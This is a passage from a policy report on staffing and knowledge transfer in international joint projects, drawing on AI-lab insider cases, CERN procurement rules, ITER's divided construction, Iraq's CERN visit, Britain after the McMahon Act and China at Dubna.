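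Two recent cases illustrate the weakness. North Korean operatives have obtained remote computing jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and some ran "laptop farms", in which an accomplice keeps the company's machines in the United States. Better identity checks would stop many of them. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, would have been harder to catch this way. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Ding of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about AI chips and software for China's benefit. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so a check at hiring could not have revealed the theft. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an office door while Ding was in China. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes.

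Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in a February 2026 risk report that its current security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) quote this statement in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* and add that even the best personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, since foreign agents are hard to catch. They want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how they vet people for high-risk roles, how many they have flagged, and how many have each kind of model access. Members of a joint project would need the same information from one another.

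Stricter vetting makes recruiting harder. The 2025 AI Frontiers article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that a standard government check can take months or years and that, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. That figure is based on where people took their first degrees, so it includes some who have since become American citizens. American investigators could seldom verify these researchers' early lives, whatever their citizenship, because the records and neighbours are in China. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told the magazine that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

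The Army had taken over responsibility for checking people on the Manhattan Project, and it accepted London's word for the British mission. The same article's claim that the FBI thoroughly checked everyone on the project is therefore wrong. A modern project modeled on the reputation of wartime security rather than its actual record would expect too much from its checks.

Companies also have less freedom than governments to choose staff by nationality. Belfield notes that American employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it, and expects that full government-style security would severely hurt recruitment and slow research. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their ten most important priorities.

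One way to reduce this burden is to reserve thorough vetting for fewer people. Sella Nevo, who led a study by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model. So the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. In the invented project above, checking the 100 people with such access would wrongly flag about 5 of them, and investigators could spend weeks on each case. The other 1,900 would still need ordinary checks, because some might write the training code or run the computer accounts.

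China has meanwhile tightened control over its own experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might disclose secrets. The next month, other outlets reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had to hand in their passports. Neither measure was a published law, and outsiders cannot tell how widely officials apply them.

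In a joint project with Chinese members, the candidates from China would be people Beijing had allowed to leave, and Beijing could refuse to let them travel again after a visit home. A background check would find nothing wrong with these candidates, so the staffing agreement would have to protect against this risk. It could require every member to let its nationals on staff, and their families, travel freely throughout the appointment.

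## Deciding what members may take home: skills and contracts at CERN and ITER

When their appointments end, staff go home with what they learned on the job. Vetting is meant to keep out people who would pass on secrets, but governments join these projects partly to learn, so they have to agree on what each may take home. CERN collects money from its members and buys what it needs, so they gain mainly through training and contracts. ITER's members contribute mostly parts that they make at home, so they gain manufacturing experience.

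### How CERN trains people and shares out contracts

CERN has 25 full member states, but its research involves many more countries. In *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities*, Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues (2026) counted 160,860 scientific and technical outputs from 1989 to 2024, involving 4,654 institutions in 128 countries. Most of these outputs are free to read, so a government has access to the published physics whether or not it funds CERN.

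Many of CERN's visiting physicists remain employed by a university at home. They spend months or years on an experiment, learn more than they would from reading the laboratory's papers, and return with practical experience of magnets, detectors and large-scale computing.

Governments can count contracts more easily than skills. CERN spent 633 million Swiss francs on purchases in 2025, and CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* sets out how it measures each member's industrial return:

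return coefficient = (state's share of CERN's purchases) ÷ (state's share of contributions to the budget)

Both shares cover the previous four calendar years. A state that paid 16 percent of the budget and whose firms won 8 percent of the purchases would score 0.5. CERN calls a state well balanced for supplies if it scores at least 1.0, but requires only 0.4 for long-term on-site services such as cleaning and maintenance. The calculation leaves out utilities, purchases made with outside funds, goods from non-member states and orders below 2,000 francs. CERN credits each order to the country where a firm made the goods or last substantially transformed them, so a Swedish dealer who resells German pumps raises Germany's score.

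Two purchasing rules favour firms from states with low coefficients. If the lowest bid on a larger supply contract comes from a well-balanced state, CERN can offer the next two bidders, if they come from poorly balanced states, a chance to win the contract by matching the price. CERN can also invite bids only from the 12 states with the lowest coefficients if it expects enough competition. Under the earlier version of this rule, CERN could no longer approach a state's firms in this way once the state's coefficient had passed 0.4. In *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, Lara, CERN's head of procurement, listed the resulting "yo-yo effect" as a weakness of the system.

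For the year from March 2026, CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 12 member and associate member states as well balanced for supplies and 24 as poorly balanced. The host states, France and Switzerland, are well balanced, while Germany and the United Kingdom are poorly balanced. A state's score is its share of contracts divided by its share of budget contributions. Both sets of shares add up to 100 percent, so if some states score above 1.0, others must score below it. CERN aims only to have no more than three states under 0.4. In 2025 there were two, Norway and Israel.

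The coefficient measures money but not learning. A state could score 1.0 by selling CERN concrete and office furniture, while another could score 0.6 and learn to make superconducting magnets. The UN's desirable ranges have a similar flaw because they count posts of every rank alike.

### What firms gain from CERN contracts

Schmied (1977), in *A study of economic utility resulting from CERN contracts*, interviewed some 130 European firms about the extra sales and lower costs they attributed to working for CERN. The firms had sold CERN goods worth 394 million Swiss francs and estimated their gains at 1,665 million, or about 4.2 francs for every franc of sales to CERN. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 across fields.

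A second study, published by CERN staff in 1984, estimated that CERN's purchases from 1973 to 1982 would by 1987 produce gains for firms equal to 60 percent of the organisation's cost. This figure comes from *Technology Transfer and Technological Learning through CERN's procurement activity* (Bianchi-Streit 2004), a presentation by one of the study's authors. Both studies' totals include years after publication, so they are partly forecasts.

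Neither study rules out the possibility that firms good enough to supply CERN would have found the same customers anyway. The interviewers relied on managers to judge what would have happened without CERN, and managers who hoped for more orders had a reason to exaggerate its contribution. Extra sales also overstate the benefit, because a firm has to spend money to make what it sells. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016, avoids this by counting only the extra profit from later sales to other customers. At a profit margin of 10 percent, 300 francs of extra sales yield 30 francs of profit.

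In a 2003 survey, Erkko Autio and colleagues asked 154 suppliers what had changed in their businesses. These suppliers accounted for about half of CERN's procurement spending from 1997 to 2001. About 38 percent had designed new products, 44 percent reported learning about technology, 42 percent did more business abroad and 13 percent had set up new research teams. These answers are more concrete than an estimate of sales, but firms with a success to report may have been more likely to reply.

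In *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures*, Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues used company accounts instead of managers' opinions. CERN gave them its records of orders from 1995 to 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider, its 27-kilometre particle accelerator. The records listed 1,296 suppliers with at least one order above 10,000 francs, and the researchers found usable accounts for about 360 of them, covering 1991 to 2014. They compared each firm before and after its first CERN order, allowing for its size and for changes in the wider economy.

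After their first CERN order, firms tended to hold more intangible assets (the study's stand-in for research spending), file more patents, and become more productive and profitable. High-tech orders accounted for most of this pattern. Firms that sold CERN ordinary catalogue products mostly showed no significant change.

Comparing each firm with its own past only partly answers the objection. A firm that was always excellent would show no change, but one that was already improving would show gains even without CERN. A company that hired better engineers in 1996 might win a CERN order in 1998 and file patents in 2000, without the order having caused the patents. Technological strength and CERN's return rules both help firms win collider orders. Castelnovo and colleagues therefore call their result a correlation. The gap between high-tech and catalogue suppliers suggests that firms learned from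 solving new problems for CERN, but improving firms may also be more likely to get the difficult orders. A comparison with firms that narrowly lost CERN tenders would be a stronger test.

*Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, a 2019 study, reviews other work with a similar result, in which suppliers innovated more when CERN invited them to help develop products that were not available off the shelf. A joint project meant to help its members learn should therefore count joint development contracts separately from its other purchases. Otherwise, a government could receive its full share of the money while the useful skills went elsewhere.

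### Building one reactor in seven places

Europe bears five elevenths of ITER's construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear one eleventh each. The members make about nine tenths of their contributions in parts and services, which their Domestic Agencies order, usually from companies at home. Governments wanted work on the hardest components, so the members divided many of these among several countries. Six of the seven members made niobium-tin strand, the superconducting wire inside ITER's strongest magnets.

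Under the ITER agreement's annex on intellectual property, a member owns what it invents during its ITER work but must let the other members use it without payment in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion power, it must offer them a licence on terms no worse than those it gives outsiders. The annex gives more protection to what a company knew before ITER, especially its trade secrets. Every member can therefore use the inventions, but only the member that made a part gains the practical knowledge of how to make it, such as which welds crack and how to prevent it.

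The evidence on what China, South Korea and India gained for their own fusion programmes is weaker than the evidence on CERN's suppliers, and consists mostly of dates and products. Western Superconducting Technologies, founded in Xi'an in 2003, supplied China's strand for ITER and later sold superconducting wire for medical scanners, so it plausibly learned from the work. But China's own superconducting fusion machine, EAST, first ran in September 2006, two months before the members signed the ITER agreement. South Korea began work on its machine, KSTAR, in 1995 and made niobium-tin magnets for it before producing its parts for ITER.

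The objection about strong firms therefore applies to countries too. China and South Korea brought considerable skill to ITER, and both spent heavily on fusion at home. China is now building BEST, a machine in Hefei meant to produce a plasma heated largely by its own fusion reactions. China aims to finish it in 2027, long before ITER can attempt such a plasma. Work on ITER may have sped this up, but one cannot tell from the dates by how much.

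India's gain is easier to see in heavy engineering than in fusion. The Indian company Larsen & Toubro made ITER's cryostat, the steel vacuum chamber about 30 metres high that encloses the reactor. India's own superconducting fusion machine is far smaller than ITER. A fairer test would compare what each country can now do with the components it made for ITER against what it can do with those it did not make.

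### What the divided work cost ITER

Splitting a component among several members means paying several times to learn how to make it. ITER's *Annual Report 2013* shows a prototype radial plate, a steel part that holds the superconductor inside one of the reactor's large D-shaped coils, at the Italian firm SIMIC. Europe was supplying ten of these coils and Japan nine, so Japan had to develop its own production. Duplication also provides backup suppliers. When Europe's work on the reactor's vacuum vessel fell behind, the members moved two of the vessel's nine sections to South Korea, which was already making others.

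The split between ITER's central staff and the Domestic Agencies did more damage. The central staff are responsible for the design, but each agency controls its own budget. When the central staff change a drawing, an agency may have to pay for the resulting work, so it has a reason to resist or delay, and the central staff cannot order it to spend more.

The ITER agreement requires an outside assessment of the management every two years. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the 2013 assessment by the American firm Madia & Associates called ITER's leadership "weak" and urged the Council to speed up the choice of a new Director-General. *ITER Fusion Project Gets Slammed by Review*, a February 2014 news report, says the assessment found serious problems in leadership, management and governance. The Council let only its own members and a few senior managers read the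 assessment, which kept the findings from most of the staff and companies whose work they concerned. Robert Iotti, the Council's chair, said the Council feared that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement would read the assessment as a verdict of failure.

At a special meeting that month, the Council approved reforms in response to all the recommendations. ITER (2014) said the reforms would cover the central organisation, the Domestic Agencies and the Council itself. GAO, which audits US federal spending for Congress, found that the cost of the American share had grown substantially since 2006. It judged that the Department of Energy could not set a firm baseline for that share, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule.

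In March 2015 the Council appointed a new Director-General, Bernard Bigot, and endorsed an action plan. Bigot set up an executive board where he and the heads of the Domestic Agencies made decisions together, and a central reserve fund could pay for design changes. These measures addressed the agencies' reasons for resisting, but they came more than eight years after the members signed the agreement and after most agencies had placed large orders.

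In 2022 ITER found that the edges of vacuum vessel sections made in South Korea departed from the design, and that cooling pipes on heat shields had cracked. Repairs contributed to the new schedule ITER presented in 2024, which puts its first full fusion experiments in 2039. A member that builds something for the first time learns from its mistakes, but all seven ITER members bear the delay. Russia still makes parts for ITER, though CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024.

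A joint project could keep more of the benefit at lower cost by giving the central staff a budget for changes from the start. It could also have one member make each critical component while engineers from the other members work on the production line. Those engineers would learn less than by running their own factory, but more than from a licence and a set of drawings.

### Iraq and the CERN magnet

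Purchasing rules and licences do not cover what a visitor learns. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later led Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, worked at CERN in the 1970s as a researcher from Imperial College London, although Iraq was not a member. He published 12 papers on experiments at Birmingham and CERN between 1967 and 1976, and was back in Baghdad by the middle of the 1970s.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from André Gsponer, a physicist who worked on a CERN experiment called NA10. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008), an Iraqi engineer came to CERN in the spring of 1979 and said that Jafar had sent him. He asked Klaus Freudenreich, the physicist in charge of NA10's large magnet, for details of its construction. He said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting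 magnet, and NA10's was not superconducting. Freudenreich, who had worked with Jafar at CERN, mentioned the visit to Gsponer.

Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium with calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, follow a slightly tighter curve than the heavier ones, so separate containers can collect the two. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Gsponer noticed that the NA10 magnet had six gaps, each with room for a calutron's separation tank.

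He left CERN in 1980 to work on disarmament. His draft paper for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned Iraq's interest in large magnets, but he cut the passage, partly because he feared for his own safety and that of his former colleagues. In 1991, after the Gulf War, UN inspectors found calutrons in Iraq. The visit became public only in 1995, when the journalist Suren Erkman reported it in the *Journal de Genève*.

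Freudenreich told Erkman that the information he gave was in the published scientific literature. To his knowledge, the engineer saw neither the original engineering plans nor the special processes CERN had developed to make the magnet. CERN's Director-General, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, wrote to the newspaper that CERN did no secret work and that the article itself showed no direct link to Iraq's bomb. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, wrote that the magnet's design was "of no conceivable interest for calutrons" and that Gsponer had invented the connection.

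The visit is well attested. Freudenreich confirmed it to a journalist, and the Director-General repeated the account in the letter without disputing it. The number of visitors is less certain because Gsponer mentions one engineer in some places and several in others. His explanation of the visit seems more plausible than Steinberger's dismissal, because Iraq did go on to build calutrons. But the evidence that CERN's magnet helped is weak. Iraq's calutrons used a different design, and Gsponer and his co-author Jean-Pierre Hurni concede that Iraqi engineers would have had considerable trouble copying the NA10 magnet.

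Iraqi accounts also put the main decision later. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written after the UN inspections, reports that Iraqi officials traced their secret enrichment programme to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Jafar later wrote that his team compared enrichment methods in the second half of that year and chose calutrons partly because open publications described them reasonably well. Gsponer replies that a government planning a bomb would have studied every method from the beginning. The two accounts are compatible if Iraq explored calutrons in 1979 and committed to them in 1981, but the visit does not prove that a programme already existed.

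Khidhir Hamza, another senior scientist in the Iraqi programme, described a more direct gain. He said that Iraq found two or three American programs for designing magnets at CERN, that Jafar brought the "entire CERN library" home in 1974, and that other Iraqis later returned with tapes. If true, this would have been more useful than a conversation about one magnet. But Albright and O'Neill (1999), who published the interviews in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, called Hamza's own report deficient and found inconsistencies in what he told them, which he did not clear up. In the published extracts, for example, he says that Iraq sought the programs in the 1970s for its calutron work, but also says of equipment it bought late in that decade that "there was no EMIS then" (EMIS is the technical name for the calutron method).

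Hamza also listed American university libraries, conferences and equipment makers among Iraq's sources, and said that one agent copied about 300 reports at the University of Wisconsin. Davis and Kay estimated that the programme that followed employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. One visit to Geneva can have made little difference to a programme of that size. Jafar's years of training in particle physics probably mattered more, but he received much of it at British universities.

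None of this was a leak, if Freudenreich was right about what he told the engineer. He broke no rule by answering, since CERN's convention requires openness about its work. A project with dangerous knowledge could not be that open. Jafar's case shows that classifying documents would not be enough either, since he took home mainly skills and acquaintances. The project would have to decide which skills each post will teach before anyone fills it, and give staff somewhere to report questions that do not fit the reason given for asking them. Freudenreich noticed such a mismatch in 1979, but he and Gsponer could only discuss it with each other.

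## Estimating what a partner keeps when cut off: Britain and the McMahon Act

Unlike Jafar, who took skills home from a laboratory with no secrets to guard, Britain's scientists came home from the Manhattan Project. From August 1946, American law barred their former colleagues from sharing most atomic information with them. Britain still exploded its own atomic bomb in October 1952. Its experience helps in estimating what a state keeps after its people go home, because the records show roughly where the British worked and which problems they later had to solve for themselves.

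### What Britain brought

Frisch and Peierls's 1940 calculation led the British government to set up a committee code-named MAUD. By July 1941 the committee's research at several universities had convinced it that a uranium bomb was feasible. Fakley, a senior scientist at Britain's defence ministry, notes in *The British Mission* (1983) that the committee gave less attention to plutonium, a man-made element that also works in bombs. It doubted that a plutonium bomb was practicable, thought production would take enormous resources, and did not know that physicists at Berkeley, California, were already working on the element. So plutonium was Britain's weakest subject before the partnership began.

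Britain and the United States were each least willing to share nuclear research when they believed they had the lead. When Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941, the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, quotes Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, who trusted his neighbour but was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". By August 1942 the Americans were ahead, and when Britain offered full cooperation they put the question off. The US Army's security rules soon cut the exchange of information to two subjects, gaseous diffusion and heavy water.

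### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Under the *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries would never use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work from Washington.

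The terms on information were less generous than the rest. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange research fully, but only with people "engaged in the same sections of the field". The committee would approve special arrangements for sharing information on the design and operation of large plants where these helped to finish the bomb sooner. Britain had no large plants and had done little work on plutonium, so it had almost no right to learn how the Americans produced plutonium.

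The United States kept its promise about British consent during the war. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes how Britain formally authorised the atomic bombing of Japan, a step that most histories pass over.

### Where the British worked

The two sides then exchanged progress reports, and the scale of the American effort astonished the British. General Groves already expected his project to cost more than $1 billion, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds in 1943. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America, concluded that Britain should drop its wartime project at home and send its people to help.

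| Site | Work done there | British access |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | 19 scientists, but none in the groups on plutonium preparation, chemistry and metallurgy |
| Berkeley, California | Separating uranium with calutrons | About 35 people, fully part of the American team; most stayed until the war ended |
| Gaseous diffusion programme | Separating uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers | A team that left by autumn 1944 |
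| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | One visit by Chadwick |
| Montreal and Chalk River, Canada | Heavy-water reactors and plutonium chemistry | British, Canadian and French staff |

Most of these details come from Fakley. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, is the source for the Hanford visit and adds that the British learned much about plutonium through their work at Los Alamos. So they knew what properties the metal needed for a bomb, but not how to make it in quantity.

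According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), Groves gave the British limited roles so that none of them would see the whole project. At Los Alamos they were restricted more in the subjects they could work on than in the rank they could hold. Six of the 19 headed joint groups. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. Egon Bretscher led experiments on fusion weapons. James Tuck suggested explosive lenses, shaped charges that direct a blast inwards to squeeze a plutonium core evenly.

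Lee (2022) found in *Crucial Helpful Practically Nil* that verdicts on the value of this work differ widely. Hans Bethe, who ran the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, called the British "absolutely essential" to its work, according to the web history *British Mission*. Groves praised them but said that the United States could have built the bomb without them. Both may be right, since Bethe went on to say that without the British the weapon might have been considerably less efficient, not that it would never have been built. What mattered for Britain's later programme was that its people had worked at the centre of the design.

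### What the McMahon Act cut off

President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, on 1 August 1946. The act moved the American atomic programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category of information called "restricted data". This covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish.

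The McMahon Act restricted information by subject, regardless of who had produced it. According to Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, British scientists lost access even to reports they had written themselves. The last of them at Los Alamos, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947.

The act allowed a court to impose death or life imprisonment for disclosure only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States, though people often say that it punished disclosure in general with death. An American engineer who sent a drawing to an old British colleague in order to help Britain risked up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $20,000. That was enough to stop informal help between people who had shared an office a year earlier.

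The act allowed international agreements only if they were treaties approved by the Senate or agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress". Neither the Quebec Agreement nor a note that Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944 met this condition. According to *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" was to continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. Brown says that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the note. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). An American president can make such promises alone, but Congress can override them with a later law, as it did here without knowing they existed.

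A spy case influenced the act. In February 1946, while Congress was working on McMahon's bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory. The original bill had offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Brown reports that the news helped opponents of any exchange, and that the title of the relevant section changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

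Fuchs confessed only in early 1950, so his spying cannot explain the McMahon Act of 1946. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain pressed for full collaboration despite the Act, and the Americans considered a proposal to bring British scientists back to the United States for a limited period. Fuchs's exposure ended the small chance of a joint programme. The physicist Bruno Pontecorvo defected to the Soviet Union later in 1950. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected in 1951.

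### Who broke faith

The dispute began before the act. On 16 November 1945 Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. The Combined Policy Committee deadlocked on 15 April 1946.

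*Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper extract from Truman's memoirs, gives both sides of the correspondence that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had shared its early research and left the large plants to the United States, believing it would have free access to the results. He also asked why the two countries should stop pooling information when they were still cooperating on raw materials.

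Truman replied that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to provide plant designs after the war. Nobody had told him that the November memorandum would do so, and he would not have signed it if they had. He also thought it wrong to help build another plant just after the three countries had asked the United Nations to control atomic energy. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, adds that American officials did not want to help build plutonium reactors in a country that would be so exposed in another war.

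Truman was right about the Quebec Agreement. Its clause on large plants covered only what would help to finish the wartime bomb, and Churchill had signed away the industrial benefits. The British had the better case on the Hyde Park note. It plainly covered postwar military work, and the United States stopped observing it without a joint decision to end it. American officials who had never seen the note did not knowingly break it, but an ally is entitled to expect a president's successor to honor his promises.

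The Americans later relied on the law, a weaker defence because Truman had refused the plant designs in April 1946, more than three months before he signed the act. When Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complained in June 1947 that the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements, the American ambassador answered that legislation prevented a full exchange, as Douglas (1947) reported to Washington. Attlee told the House of Commons in 1954 that the Truman administration had been "fully prepared" to honour the agreements until Congress stopped it, but Truman's letter contradicts this.

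British politicians also blamed one another. In that 1954 debate (Hansard 1954), Churchill published the Quebec Agreement and accused Attlee's government of letting it lapse. He said that McMahon, on seeing the text, had told him there would have been no McMahon Act if senators had known of it. According to a later answer in Hansard, they spoke at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952. McMahon had died by the time Churchill repeated the remark. In public, McMahon had said only that nobody had shown his committee the agreements and that Congress might now rethink the matter.

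Showing senators the agreement in 1946 would probably not have saved the partnership. According to a U.S. State Department record, Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were "very disturbed" when they learned that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and they pressed for an end to the provision.

The Americans got their way in January 1948, in an informal arrangement called a modus vivendi. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told Congress that the consent clause was gone. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new uranium ore equally, which Arneson says left Britain with far more than it needed and the American programme short. Now the United States would take all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and draw down a British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. In return, Britain received an exchange of information in nine areas, which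 the Americans then interpreted more narrowly than the British wanted. Lovett said of the exchange, "We stand to learn more than we give." Britain had kept much of its knowledge despite being excluded, but it lost its formal say over the bomb and much of its uranium.

### Rebuilding from notes and 20 milligrams

British ministers decided in January 1947 to make an atomic bomb, and in May the government put William Penney, who had worked on blast effects at Los Alamos, in charge of designing it. None of the British veterans had seen the whole project, so one of Penney's first steps was to combine all their notes in a single document, "Plutonium Weapon – General Description". The British bomb followed the American plutonium design that Penney and Fuchs knew.

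Building up a supply of plutonium was much harder. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing 1974), a set of extracts from the British official history, describes how the work began again in Canada. At the end of 1946 the authorities gave Robert Spence's team of 12 chemists and chemical engineers, with five assistants, until the following September to devise an industrial process for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

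During the war, the Americans had used precipitation, which turns the plutonium into a solid in batches. Spence's team chose solvent extraction, in which plutonium passes from one liquid into another as they flow through a column. The method suited continuous production, but one error in the calculations could have stopped the entire plant, and engineers expected radiation to keep them from going inside to repair it.

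The team's only plutonium was 20 milligrams from four fuel rods that an American reactor had supplied a year earlier. A Nagasaki-type bomb needed about 6 kilograms, roughly 300,000 times as much. The chemists used the 20 milligrams to plan a factory, and they delivered the process on time.

Christopher Hinton, the engineer responsible for the factories, had to start building before anyone could test the process properly. A pilot plant at Chalk River ran a year late. In the summer of 1949 Hinton feared that he would miss his target of March 1952, and research results were six to twelve months behind his schedule. Then, on the morning of a crisis meeting in June, news arrived that the first run with radioactive material had succeeded.

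Britain also had to learn how to make plutonium metal and choose an alloy for the bomb's core, since its people had not worked in the Los Alamos groups that did this. Penney's metallurgists could not be sure that their alloy would work until December 1951, when chemists at Harwell produced their first metal billet, using Canadian plutonium. The new factory at Windscale, in north-west England, made its first billet on 31 March 1952. On 3 October Britain exploded the bomb inside a ship off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia, after the United States declined to lend a test site in Nevada.

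Canada supplied laboratories, reactor fuel and plutonium in the areas where Britain had the most to learn. A state facing exclusion is much better off if another member of the project keeps working with it.

Britain also had to persuade its scientists to bring their knowledge back. When government recruiters visited Montreal at the end of 1945, the scientists there wanted nothing to do with government service. Gowing writes that many joined Harwell largely because its director was to be John Cockcroft, who had run the Canadian laboratory and won their trust. If a government treated its returning staff badly, they might take their knowledge to a university or an American company instead.

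### The French in Montreal

France, which had no part in the Quebec Agreement, also learned from the Montreal laboratory. Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had fled to England in 1940 with the world's entire supply of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Their team moved to Canada in 1942. Another French scientist, Bertrand Goldschmidt, led the Montreal section that developed a solvent process for plutonium.

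The agreement barred Britain and the United States from informing third parties without each other's consent, so these scientists worked on secrets they could not freely share with their own government. The contents list of the US Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) places their return home under "New Partnership Strains".

They went home anyway. Kowarski directed the building of France's first reactor, which started up in December 1948, and Goldschmidt's chemists extracted the country's first plutonium a year later. France did not test a bomb until 1960, but its government decided to build one much later than Britain's did, so the test date is a poor guide to what French scientists had learned in Canada.

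### How much time the cutoff cost

The test had to wait for plutonium, so any delay caused by the cutoff came mainly from missing knowledge of Hanford, where Britain had had almost no access. American drawings would have spared Spence's team much of its research and let Hinton start his chemical plant with more confidence, but they would not have given Britain the steel, skilled engineers and money it lacked after the war. A delay of one to two years is a reasonable guess, though nobody can test it. Britain took seven years from the end of the war to test a bomb, while the Soviet Union, which had stolen designs and spent far more, took four.

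Congress relaxed the law in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had alarmed Washington and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Fakley says that when the two sides compared their weapons, the developments of the previous eleven years proved "remarkably similar". He worked on the British side and had some reason to flatter it. Britain modelled its later weapons on American designs, which suggests that the American designs were better or cheaper to make even where the principles matched. Still, American secrecy had not stopped Britain from mastering the principles.

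A similar estimate for any joint project can start from a list of the steps needed to make the product. For each step, the other members would ask whether the partner's staff have done the work, watched others do it, or only know that it is possible. The partner can work on most of its gaps at the same time, so the delay is closer to the time needed to close the longest gap than to the total for all of them. In 1946 Britain had done much of the design work and studied reactors in Canada, but it had almost no experience of extracting plutonium on an industrial scale. The estimate must also allow for what the partner had before it joined. Britain had uranium, physicists who could start the work without American help, and a friendly country, Canada, to work in. A poorer member with fewer specialists would keep less.

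The threat of exclusion is therefore strongest early in a project and weakens as the partner's staff learn each step. A member that wants to keep the threat credible has a motive to welcome foreign colleagues into design but keep them away from production, as Groves did. Its partner has the opposite motive and should ask for production posts before it gives up its own programme, as Britain did in 1943.

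## When a partner walks out: Chinese scientists at Dubna

Congress shut Britain out of American atomic work in 1946, but China chose to leave the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in 1965. The socialist states had founded the institute nine years earlier as their counterpart to CERN. It did open physics research at Dubna, about 100 kilometres north of Moscow. By the time China left, several of the scientists it had sent there had gone home and worked on its atomic bomb.

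### A secret site becomes a joint institute

In 1946 the Soviet government decided to build a particle accelerator at Dubna as part of its secret atomic project. An accelerator drives particles such as protons to high speeds so physicists can study their collisions. An archive note from JINR (2026) includes a recollection that for several years people did not know what the workers were building.

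By August 1955 one accelerator was running at Dubna, and a second, which would be the most powerful in the world, was under construction. That month Soviet physicists heard about the plans for CERN at a United Nations conference in Geneva. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, they proposed something similar to their own government, which agreed to declassify the machines. Eleven states signed the founding agreement in Moscow on 26 March 1956, and North Vietnam joined later that year.

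A Committee of Plenipotentiaries, with a representative from each government, approved the institute's plans and elected its leaders. The first director was Dmitry Blokhintsev, a Soviet physicist who had run the world's first nuclear power station. He had two vice-directors, Marian Danysz from Poland and Václav Votruba from Czechoslovakia, and led an academic council with members from the other countries. The Soviet Union hosted the institute and held its top post, which Blokhintsev kept until 1965.

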